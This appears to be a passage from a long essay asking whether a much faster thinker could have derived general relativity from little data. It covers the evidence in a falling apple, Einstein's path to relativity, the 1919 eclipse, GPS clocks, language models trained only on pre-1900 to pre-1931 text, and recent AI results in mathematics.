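where *P*(data | A) is the probability of seeing the data if A is true. The last term is the evidence in bits. Yudkowsky gives the limit on learning in the same terms: one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly chosen bits can therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones.

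The prior is how plausible each hypothesis was before the data. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for every extra bit of length, so simple theories start out much more probable. Yudkowsky reportedly estimates that the laws of physics take 500 bits to write down. A theory of that length needs roughly 500 bits of evidence to become a serious candidate. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, so the claim about the apple is less absurd than it sounds.

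But very few of those bits have anything to do with gravity. If two theories predict the same pixels, the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so even a million frames don't change the prior odds. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle, saying that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Solomonoff's reasoner also differs greatly from a fast human because it considers every possible program, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits. A machine that searched them one by one would gain little from running 10,000 times faster, because it could search programs only about 13 bits longer in the same time. Any real mind has to guess which theories are worth considering, as Einstein did.

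### What a webcam can resolve

It takes two frames to measure the apple's speed and at least three to detect its acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 2.2 centimetres by the third. At the Earth's surface *GM*/*rc*² is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so relativity changes that distance by roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is more than 60 million times smaller than a pixel. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing them to the size of the correction would take more than 10¹⁵ measurements. Even then, an observer who didn't know the Earth's mass could explain the difference by assuming a slightly heavier planet.

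The frames therefore provide almost no evidence for Einstein over Newton, so general relativity's place on the AI's list depends on the prior probability the AI gives it.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued against this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's actual claim was weaker, but most of titotal's objections apply to it too.

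titotal accepts that a few frames teach a lot. If the apple turns slightly, points near the middle of its image move further than points near the edge, so the AI could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. But returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains hardly anything new. What the AI sees may even count against Newton, since two apples dropped side by side show no sign of attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but this moves each of them only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, having used the same number for the force and the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose an enormous mass somewhere out of shot. It could more easily suppose that the ground pulls on everything,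 or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

titotal then reveals that both pictures in the essay are computer graphics. No law of gravity shaped them beyond whatever the animators found convenient.

One commenter pointed out that general relativity also predicts Newton's force law, to a very good approximation, so observing that law is no reason to prefer Newton's theory. Which theory the AI favored would then depend on which it found simpler, and a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might judge simplicity differently from humans. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter replied that a theory can be simple to state and very hard to compute, like the accepted theory of the strong nuclear force. titotal then granted that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows everything Einstein knew,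 but not for someone who has seen only three frames, and the commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Others argued about how much the hypothesis must include besides the laws of physics. To predict pixels, it must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and these "bridge rules" take far more bits than the laws do. An ideal reasoner might therefore prefer more complicated laws with simpler bridge rules. One participant guessed that a gigabyte of video would be enough to identify the true physics, but nobody did the calculation.

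titotal seems right about the evidence, and Yudkowsky may still be right that the theory would be on the list. Having it there would be useful, because it tells the reasoner what to measure next. Evidence can also lie around for a long time before anyone sees what it means. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, argues that Galileo had the knowledge and skill to find universal gravitation in that year, 76 years before Newton published it.

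### What Einstein started from

Einstein began with a few facts that others had established with good instruments. Experiments with light supported the idea that its speed is the same for every observer, which he made a postulate of special relativity in 1905. Objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, and by 1890 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had checked this to about one part in twenty million. Newton's law of gravity predicted the motions of the planets so well that any new theory had to agree with it closely.

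In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on anyone in a small enough space, which physicists call the equivalence principle. *Secret Clocks* (Kaiser, 2026) explains how Einstein used this principle to derive the effect of gravity on clocks. Suppose light travels down a height *h* inside a rocket that accelerates upwards at *g*. The trip takes a time *h*/*c*, and in that time the floor gains a speed of *gh*/*c*. Because the floor is now moving towards the light, wave crests reach it more often than they left the ceiling, by a fraction *gh*/*c*². If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, the same must happen in a building on the ground, so a clock on the top floor must run faster than one in the basement by that fraction.

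Einstein did not infer gravitational redshift from any observation. Over the height of a 22-metre tower, the frequency shift is 2.4 parts in 10¹⁵, and nobody measured it convincingly until Robert Pound and Glen Rebka did at Harvard in 1959–60.

By 1912 Einstein had concluded that gravity must also affect geometry. His former classmate Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun to develop in the 1850s for unrelated reasons. Einstein and Grossmann published a draft of the theory in 1913.

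### Wrong by half

In 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity gives 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much. Einstein's earlier calculation included the slowing of time near the Sun but assumed that space there is flat. In general relativity space is curved too, which adds an equal amount of bending.

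The assumption also spoiled his first calculation for Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530″ of this movement per century. Astronomers had known since 1859 that this left part of the movement unexplained, and by Einstein's time they put the remainder at 45″ ± 5″. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out the draft theory's prediction in June 1913. They got 1,821″, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. But they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, their answer was a hundred times too large. The correct result was 18″, less than half of what they needed.

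Einstein kept the theory anyway. Janssen and Renn consider this rational, since some other effect might have supplied the missing 25″ or so. The two friends tried the Sun's rotation, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) also discusses why Einstein carried on, and describes another calculation in the same manuscript, which tested whether the draft equations hold for a rotating observer. They do not, but Einstein made errors with a sign and some factors of two and concluded that they do. He did not realise that the equations fail this test until the autumn of 1915.

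He then replaced the equations within weeks. On 18 November 1915 he presented a new result for Mercury, which in modern notation is

advance per orbit = 6π*GM* / (*ac*²(1 − *e*²))

Here *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* measures how elongated the orbit is. The advance is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43″ per century. The formula contains nothing Einstein could adjust to fit the observations. The relativistic effect is detectable in Mercury's orbit but not in a falling apple because *GM*/*rc*² is more than 35 times larger at Mercury's orbit than at the Earth's surface, and because astronomers had tracked Mercury for more than two centuries while the tiny shifts added up.

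The mathematician David Hilbert, who was working on the same problem, congratulated Einstein on how fast he could calculate. Einstein had practised on the draft theory in 1913 but did not mention this.

Einstein's 1911 prediction for the bending of starlight was wrong, and he corrected it four years later through further reasoning, without help from astronomers. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, note that attempts to measure the bending at the eclipses of 1912, 1914 and 1918 produced no published results. A mind running 10,000 times faster than Einstein's could have done all his thinking from 1907 to 1915, mistakes included, in about seven hours, with only about two of them lost to the error about rotation.

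But old data did help. In a letter of November 1915, Einstein listed the 18″ among his reasons for abandoning the draft. New data might have helped too. A successful expedition in 1914 would have found about twice the bending that Einstein then expected, a strong hint that his theory was missing something.

Reasoning from good principles could also lead to a different theory. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a rival theory of gravity that was consistent, compatible with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's. It predicted that the Sun does not bend light and that Mercury's perihelion should move slightly backwards. In 1952 Einstein told the physicist Max Born that his own equations would be convincing without any of the usual tests, because they remove the privileged frames of reference in older physics. That may be true, but anyone choosing between the two theories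 in 1915 had good reason to check them against Mercury's orbit.

### The 1919 eclipse

During a total eclipse, astronomers can photograph stars that appear close to the Sun and compare their positions with photographs of the same stars at night. On 29 May 1919 the Sun stood in front of an unusually good field of bright stars, and British teams observed the eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. They wanted to find out whether starlight passing near the Sun bent by 0.87″, by 1.75″ or not at all.

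| Instrument | Usable plates | Bending at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch telescope | 7 | 1.98″ ± 0.18″ |
| Príncipe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61″ ± 0.45″ |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 0.93″ or 1.52″, depending on the analysis |

The astrographs were telescopes built for photographing wide areas of sky. The one at Sobral went out of focus during the eclipse, and the team discarded its result of 0.93″. This later looked suspicious, because the result was close to the value Einstein had abandoned. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Arthur Eddington of bias. Eddington had led the Príncipe team and favoured Einstein's theory.

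Later work has weakened the accusation. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, finds that Frank Dyson's group at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates without Eddington and decided to drop the astrograph data. Dyson did not share Eddington's liking for the theory, according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019). Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour had confused the scatter between plates with the uncertainty of the final result, which also includes errors common to all the plates. They also combined all three data sets by standard methods and got a value slightly above Einstein's. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) reports that a later remeasurement of the 4-inch plates gave 1.90″ ± 0.11″.

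If the errors follow a bell curve, the 4-inch result favours 1.75″ over 0.87″ by about 26 bits, or odds of roughly 80 million to one. The Príncipe result adds only about two bits. The astrograph is a good reason to distrust the 26-bit figure, because a mirror that distorts in the heat can shift every star in the same direction, and formulas for random errors don't account for such a shift.

### Did the test take eight years?

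Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, write that general relativity went eight years without a test on new data, and that the delay held up no real progress. Eight years is the time from the 1911 prediction to the 1919 eclipse. But the theory tested at the eclipse dates from November 1915, so the delay was three and a half years, or just under four counting until Dyson's and Eddington's teams announced the results. A shorter delay makes it easier to argue that little was lost, but a quick test would have contradicted the 1911 prediction.

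They also argue that Mercury's orbit had already settled the matter, and that scientists insist on new observations only to guard against hindsight and cheating. This is partly right, because a theory with no adjustable parameters deserves credit for explaining an old measurement. Mercury's orbit was also strong evidence against Newton's theory, unless one added an unseen planet or something similar.

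The Mercury result was weaker evidence against other new theories. If the predictions of possible rivals were spread evenly between −100″ and +100″, one in twenty would land within 5″ of the observed 45″ by luck. Einstein tried only a few sets of equations, so luck probably doesn't explain his success. A mind that could try thousands of theories in an afternoon would find many that fitted Mercury. Unless it strongly preferred simple theories, it would need a fresh test more than Einstein did.

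Yudkowsky and Soares add that a capable civilisation could have tested the theory sooner by looking for the effects of black holes, or in less than a day with clocks on satellites if it already had spaceflight. In 1915 nobody had satellites or atomic clocks, and most of relativity's predictions could not be tested until the necessary apparatus existed.

| Prediction | Derived | First accepted measurement | What the measurement needed |
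|---|---|---|---|
| Moving clocks run slow | 1905 | 1938 | Beams of fast hydrogen ions |
| Clocks run faster higher up | 1907 | 1959–60 | A newly discovered effect in atomic nuclei |
| Mercury's extra advance | 1915 | Known since 1859 | Long records of the planet's position |
| Starlight bends by 1.75″ | 1915 | 1919 | An eclipse in front of bright stars |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | Detectors with arms four kilometres long |

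These delays cost little in practice because hardly any technology depended on the answers until satellite navigation did.

### A clock built for both outcomes

Satellite navigation is also Yudkowsky and Soares's example of skipping a test by building something that works whether or not the theory is right. They write that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Neil Ashby, a physicist who worked on relativity in GPS, gives a slightly different account in *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*. He writes that the test satellite NTS-2, launched on 23 June 1977, had a relativistic correction that engineers could switch on after launch.

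Weaker gravity makes a clock in that orbit run faster than one on the ground, while its speed slows it slightly. General relativity predicted a net gain of 446.5 parts in 10¹², about 39 millionths of a second per day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in 39 millionths of a second, so a navigation system that ignored the effect would soon be useless. The engineers ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, measured a gain of 442.5 parts in 10¹², and turned the correction on.

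Ashby writes that people were unsure of the size and even the direction of the effect, and that some doubted it was real. Kaiser, who studied the memos and review sessions, finds that few doubted relativity and that the main dispute was over how to include it. That dispute lasted nearly a decade, but it was about coordinate systems and calculations, so faster thinkers could presumably have settled it much sooner.

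The switch was an easy precaution because the theory had reduced the uncertainty to a single number. Nobody could have built a similar switch into Pearson's first silicon cell, because nobody had considered that the lithium might drift. Engineers still made ordinary mistakes in applying the theory. The first GPS satellites left the factory with a slightly wrong correction because somebody had omitted a term from the calculation. Managers learned of the error in the early 1980s and took eight years to change the specification.

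## Language models that know only the past

Researchers can train a language model, a program that learns to predict text, only on writing from before a chosen date, then ask it for a discovery that people made later. This is a crude version of rerunning the years from 1907 to 1915 with a faster Einstein. The training text of such a historical-cutoff model covers the problem but not the solution, which makes the model the most direct test of rediscovery so far.

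Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the idea well known at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, his "Einstein Test" would train an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and check whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant it as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

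A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the equivalence principle, which he called the happiest thought of his life, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with a complete library could read both papers. It would still have to realise that gravity curves space as well as slowing clocks, find the right mathematics, and avoid or correct the mistakes that delayed Einstein until 1915. Testing whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself would require a cutoff of 1906.

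In May 2026 five researchers published a more detailed protocol under the same name. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the AI has not seen and assembles everything people knew before it. Testers explain the unsolved problem without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter. The AI may then ask for experiments. The testers supply the result of any experiment that scientists of the period could have done. If they could not have done it, the AI has to suggest another approach. The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

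This version is especially relevant to the dispute between Kelly and his critics because the requests for experiments can be counted. The count would show how many experiments a good reasoner needs where human scientists needed, say, a hundred. That is close to the quantity *r* in the modified version of Amdahl's law, for which there are otherwise only guesses. The protocol is still only a proposal, and the studies people have run so far are much simpler.

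### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Hla gave it four physics problems of the kind that led physicists to quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

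Zhang (2026) describes Hla's tests in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in the journal *Nature*. The prompts included phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model failed most of the time. Its answers sounded like plausible physics, but they mostly imitated old books and showed little sign that it understood how the phenomena were connected. Occasionally it came closer, and once it suggested that the light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into many independent pulses.

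This resembles Einstein's packets of light, but Newton had also thought that light consisted of particles, and many English books from before 1900 discuss his theory. The new part in 1905 was the rule that ties a packet's energy to the light's frequency, and the model's answer contained nothing like it.

The prompts also supplied part of the answer. Physics in 1899 had many loose ends, and nobody knew which of them would overturn existing theories. If there were a thousand, telling the model which one to think about gave it about ten bits of information, in the measure used above for the falling apple. Mentioning the lift gave it much more. Einstein took two years after special relativity to think of comparing gravity with acceleration, and anyone told to imagine a physicist in an accelerating lift already has most of the equivalence principle. A person who reads a thousand answers and reports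 only the best adds up to ten more bits.

Hla used a modern language model to grade the answers. This is a practical way to grade many of them, but the grading model was trained on twentieth-century physics and may give too much credit to a vague Victorian sentence that happens to resemble it. Hla is rightly cautious about the results, since none of the answers amounts to a rediscovery of quantum mechanics or relativity.

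### Larger models, and how later knowledge gets in

The computer scientist Nick Levine and colleagues built a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used talkie for a psychology study, and in their September 2026 paper, *Time Machine Experiments*, they still counted it among the largest models of its kind.

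Levine's team wanted to see whether talkie could predict later scientific results, but they had trouble keeping later knowledge out of its training data. Old documents often have wrong dates, and scanning introduces more errors. Yakura and colleagues explain that the newest software for reading scans is built on a language model and can write present-day facts into an old page, so talkie's developers avoided it. Despite such precautions, talkie can name the American president of 1936, and according to Zhang it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

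talkie could not take Hassabis's test in any case, because relativity was famous by 1930. A more capable model with the same cutoff could be asked for the p–n junction instead. Alan Wilson published his band theory of semiconductors in 1931, so the model would have to derive both the theory and the device.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to prevent leakage, the entry of later knowledge into a model. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the scans. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on example answers from people today or from other AI models, which bring in modern ideas. Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if every word, apart from a short list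 of common ones such as "the", came from a passage in an old source.

They then measured leakage in two ways, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. The first is how much an event surprises the model:

surprise in bits per byte = log₂(1/*P*) / length in bytes

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to a description of the event and its year. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. The historical models' surprise starts to rise around their cutoff dates and ends up higher for later events, while a modern model's stays roughly flat. This shows that the cutoffs are real on the whole. But an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaks, and a later event may also look surprising just because its description contains unfamiliar words.

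The second measure is more direct. Luo and colleagues questioned each model on 1,744 of the events and used a modern model to judge whether each answer contained correct information beyond what was in the question. Correct answers about events after the cutoff count as leaks. The table gives the results for the versions trained to answer questions. Hla's model is called GPT-1900 in the study.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Knew events before cutoff | Knew events after cutoff |
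|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Actual leakage may be higher than the measured figure of below 1%, because the test can only find leaked events that a model can recall. TypewriterLM could recall only a fifth of the events from its own period. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the test misses about four for every one it finds. Some of the apparent leaks may also be lucky guesses, although two of them certainly weren't.

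Luo and colleagues traced those two answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the volumes they came from. The library's records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from decades after the cutoff had passed the filter as old text. This flaw is especially serious for a test of scientific discovery, because physicists publish new theories in journals and many physics journals began in the nineteenth century.

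### What a failure or a success would prove

The failure of Hla's model to find relativity is very weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because the model can't reliably answer even school science questions. Luo and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions from school science tests. On the harder set, Hla's model got 23.9% right, about what guessing among four options would achieve. talkie got 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model only slightly larger than Hla's, got 51.6%.

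Part of this gap comes from the modern language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in old-fashioned prose, Hla's model improved from 32.3% to 36.0% and Qwen3-4B dropped from 66.2% to 54.0%, which still left a gap of 18 percentage points.

The larger problem is probably the shortage of old text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small modern model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla's model had. Only a limited amount of text from before 1900 survives, and most of it isn't about physics. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from digitised books from Harvard's library, and 0.13% comes from papers in the Royal Society's journals. All of TypewriterLM's text is in English, whereas Einstein and Riemann published in German. A model trained this way has a worse physics library than Einstein had, and it is also worse at physics than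 he was.

A model may also fail to use what it has learned. When answers also had to include the right year, talkie's score on earlier events rose from 2.9% to 34.5% after its developers trained it to answer questions. The model presumably had most of this knowledge before that training but didn't produce it when asked. Some of the failures on physics problems may be similar.

Success would be hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the model might have read about relativity in its training text. A page explaining relativity is about 500 tokens long, or one part in a hundred million of a collection the size of TypewriterLM's, so even an extremely good filter could miss it. A model usually has to see something several times to remember it, so one such page might do no harm, but a shelf of misdated journals easily could. If a model did produce Einstein's equations, the first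 step would be to search its training text for them.

Yakura and colleagues note that telling a powerful modern model to forget everything after 1911, though much more convenient, doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly.

Another way to avoid leakage is to invent a world with different laws, which no book describes. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built an AI scientist called Albert that uses virtual instruments to explore such worlds. In one set of trials, three leading models of the time had to learn a physics in which force equals mass times velocity, rather than mass times acceleration, and they passed 6 of 15. In a more thoroughly altered world they passed none of 15. They nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would go up or down, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary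 physics. A model with no modern physics wouldn't have this weakness, so tests in invented worlds may understate what a model could do with an unfamiliar problem in the real one.

### Can a language model make the leap?

Some researchers think that larger models and cleaner text would not be enough. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues this in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from January 2026 that distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many examples. Abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling, as Einstein did when he decided that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction of this kind.

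Zahavy concedes that a modern language model with the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and Mercury's orbit from them, and that it might also have saved Einstein two years. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein and Grossmann had an equation close to the final one, but they rejected it because they wrongly believed that it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. A machine that systematically dropped one assumption after another could have found the false one.

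Zahavy argues that a model could not come up with the equivalence principle. One reason is that learning systems improve by reducing their errors, and Newton's theory left almost none to reduce. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained with an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that looked for the smallest fix would also have added a planet before it gave up flat space. The other reason is that Einstein found the principle by imagining what it feels like to fall, and said that words played no part in his thinking. A system that has only read about falling has no such feeling to draw on. Zahavy therefore suggests giving AI simulated worlds to act in, where it could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

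The first reason doesn't account for contradictions between theories, a kind of error that Zahavy's own paper describes. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, which special relativity doesn't allow. So by 1905 physics contained a contradiction, even though it predicted the planets' motions well. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find a contradiction like this in the literature. It could then test which repairs remove it. Gunnar Nordström also set out to repair gravity, and he found a different theory from Einstein's.

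The second reason depends on Einstein's recollections of how he thought. They describe how one person reached the principle, and there may be other ways. The main clue was that all objects fall at the same rate, which anyone could read in a textbook. Zahavy could still be right about present models, but the paper contains no experiment that shows it.

In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues ran an experiment on a narrower question. They trained a model on orbits from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict the orbits well, but when they examined what law it was using, they found a different, wrong law for each solar system. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains the difference by comparing Kepler with Newton. Both could predict how planets move, but only Newton's ideas could be applied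 to new problems.

The data in this experiment were more than enough to identify Newton's law, given a strong preference for one simple law over many complicated ones, but the network had no such preference. This is evidence against the idea that a good enough predictor will find the laws of physics without searching for them. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that a system could find them by writing down candidate laws and testing them, as a scientist would and a modern reasoning model could.

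In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion similar to Zahavy's by looking at what AI has already done. They sort discoveries in physics into three levels. The lowest is new solutions, predictions and devices, such as the transistor. The next is new equations and laws, such as Kepler's, and the highest is new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. As of July 2026, they had found AI discoveries at the lower two levels and none at the highest.

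They don't blame a lack of creativity. Earlier that year AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture. Mullainathan considers the Erdős result a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. AI has since settled many more well-known mathematical problems, so it is no longer plausible that these systems only repeat what they have read.

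Shalyt and colleagues think models lack the judgment to tell which new ideas are worth years of work, which is harder than producing the ideas. Leading physicists have this judgment but rarely write down how they use it, so it is another example of tacit knowledge. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, but a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that adopts provisional principles, works out their consequences, and treats every contradiction as an error to reduce. If such a system worked, it would also address Zahavy's complaint that a learner would have found nothing to correct in Newton's theory.

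The empty third category is only weak evidence that AI can't make discoveries on the scale of general relativity, though, because such discoveries are very rare. Suppose that all the world's physicists together produce one every 25 years, and that AI had been as good as all of them for the past two years. There would still be a 92% chance that AI had produced none. The absence therefore hardly distinguishes an AI that can't make such discoveries from one that is as good at them as all of humanity. It does count against an AI that makes them a thousand times faster than humans, but nobody claims to have one.

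A mathematician can check a new framework by proving things with it, but a physicist eventually has to compare a new principle with the world. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI might rediscover old theories and find the laws of invented worlds, yet find nothing comparable about the real one. That would suggest that the missing theories are too complicated to find or too hard to test, and a faster mind would run into the same problem.

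None of this limits what a speed superintelligence could do, because by definition it thinks at least as well as a human, and humans have made the leap. But if Zahavy is right, building one would take more than language models.

### Taking out one subject

Developers can also remove a subject, rather than a period of history, from a model's training data. The model still learns from trillions of tokens of modern text, so it can be large and capable, and the only question is whether it can work out the missing subject.

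Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data to make the model less useful to criminals. The company's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The new model scores 80%, and would have scored 90% without the filter. The filtered model has kept 50 of the 60 points of improvement, or 83%.

One explanation would be that hacking follows largely from understanding computers. Someone who knows exactly how a program works can find an input that breaks it without having read about anyone else doing so. The other explanation would be that the filter missed a lot. Advice to programmers on how to prevent an attack also explains the attack, and a company can't remove all such advice without making its model worse at programming. The scores alone wouldn't show how much each contributed.

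Published studies of data filtering, many of them on smaller models and on dangerous biology, have often found that the filtered models knew far less about the missing subject. The models could still use the information if somebody put it in the prompt. The size of the loss probably depends on the subject as well as the size of the model. People designed computers and wrote down how they work, so a careful reader can derive a good deal about their flaws. But which protein makes a virus more dangerous is a fact about nature that somebody had to measure.

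The same method could test the claim about energy directly. A laboratory could train a powerful model on everything except material about solar cells, then ask it for a way to turn sunlight into electricity. The laboratory would have to define "solar cell" carefully, because the light sensor in a phone camera works on nearly the same principle, as does a light-emitting diode run backwards. If the laboratory also removed material about those devices, transistors and the theory of the p–n junction, the model would have roughly the physics of 1931, but with modern mathematics and far more text to learn from than talkie had.

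## Mathematics and AI research: science that runs on computers

In pure mathematics and parts of computer science, people and machines can both produce ideas and check them on a computer. No physical experiment or observation interrupts the research loop, the cycle of forming an idea, testing it, reading the result and forming the next idea. These computation-only fields are therefore the best place to see how much faster research gets when thinking gets faster.

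Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a simple example of such a loop. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores the changed program, and the best versions go into the next round. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in 56 years.

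### A table of networks

Suppose that every computer in a network can have at most three cables and that any message must arrive within two hops. How many computers can the network contain? Each computer has at most three neighbours. Each neighbour has two cables left, which lead to at most six more computers, so the total can't exceed 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For *d* cables and *k* hops, the same counting gives

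largest size ≤ 1 + *d* [1 + (*d* − 1) + (*d* − 1)² + … + (*d* − 1)^(*k*−1)]

A network of ten exists for three cables and two hops. For most other combinations, the largest known network is smaller than the bound, and nobody knows how close to the bound a network can get. Mathematicians call finding the largest possible network the degree–diameter problem, and they keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of cables and hops.

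DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in the table's log between January and 7 October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. A computer can check each new record exactly by counting cables and hops, so a search program can use the result at once. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI search systems, but DeBardeleben does not claim to have shown that AI caused it, and the log is incomplete for earlier years. A new record also does not prove that no larger network is possible.

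### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 results, which an unreleased model had produced after being given about 4,000 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly between $100 and $1,000 per result. If all 4,000 attempts had taken three hours each, one copy of the model would have needed 500 days to finish them, while a thousand copies working in parallel could have finished in half a day.

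Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. The fully solved problems are about 6% of all those the model tried. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics. The results also depend on one another. One proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for each equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

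Much of what the model contributed was new uses for known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, swapping one kind of geometric object for another, in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He still called the solutions deeply creative. If many open problems can be solved by combining methods from separate papers, a fast reader has a large advantage even without inventing anything radically new.

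Sometimes the whole answer is already in print. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's problems. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved", including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

### How important were the problems?

OpenAI's list included many important problems, although a company that chooses its own problems can make its model look better than it is. According to Leech and colleagues, the results cover 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the recent change unprecedented in the history of science. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By December 2026, AI systems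 and people who relied heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

Leech and colleagues found that most of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are general proofs and only 78, or 21%, are counterexamples. The release therefore doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because it can try millions of cases.

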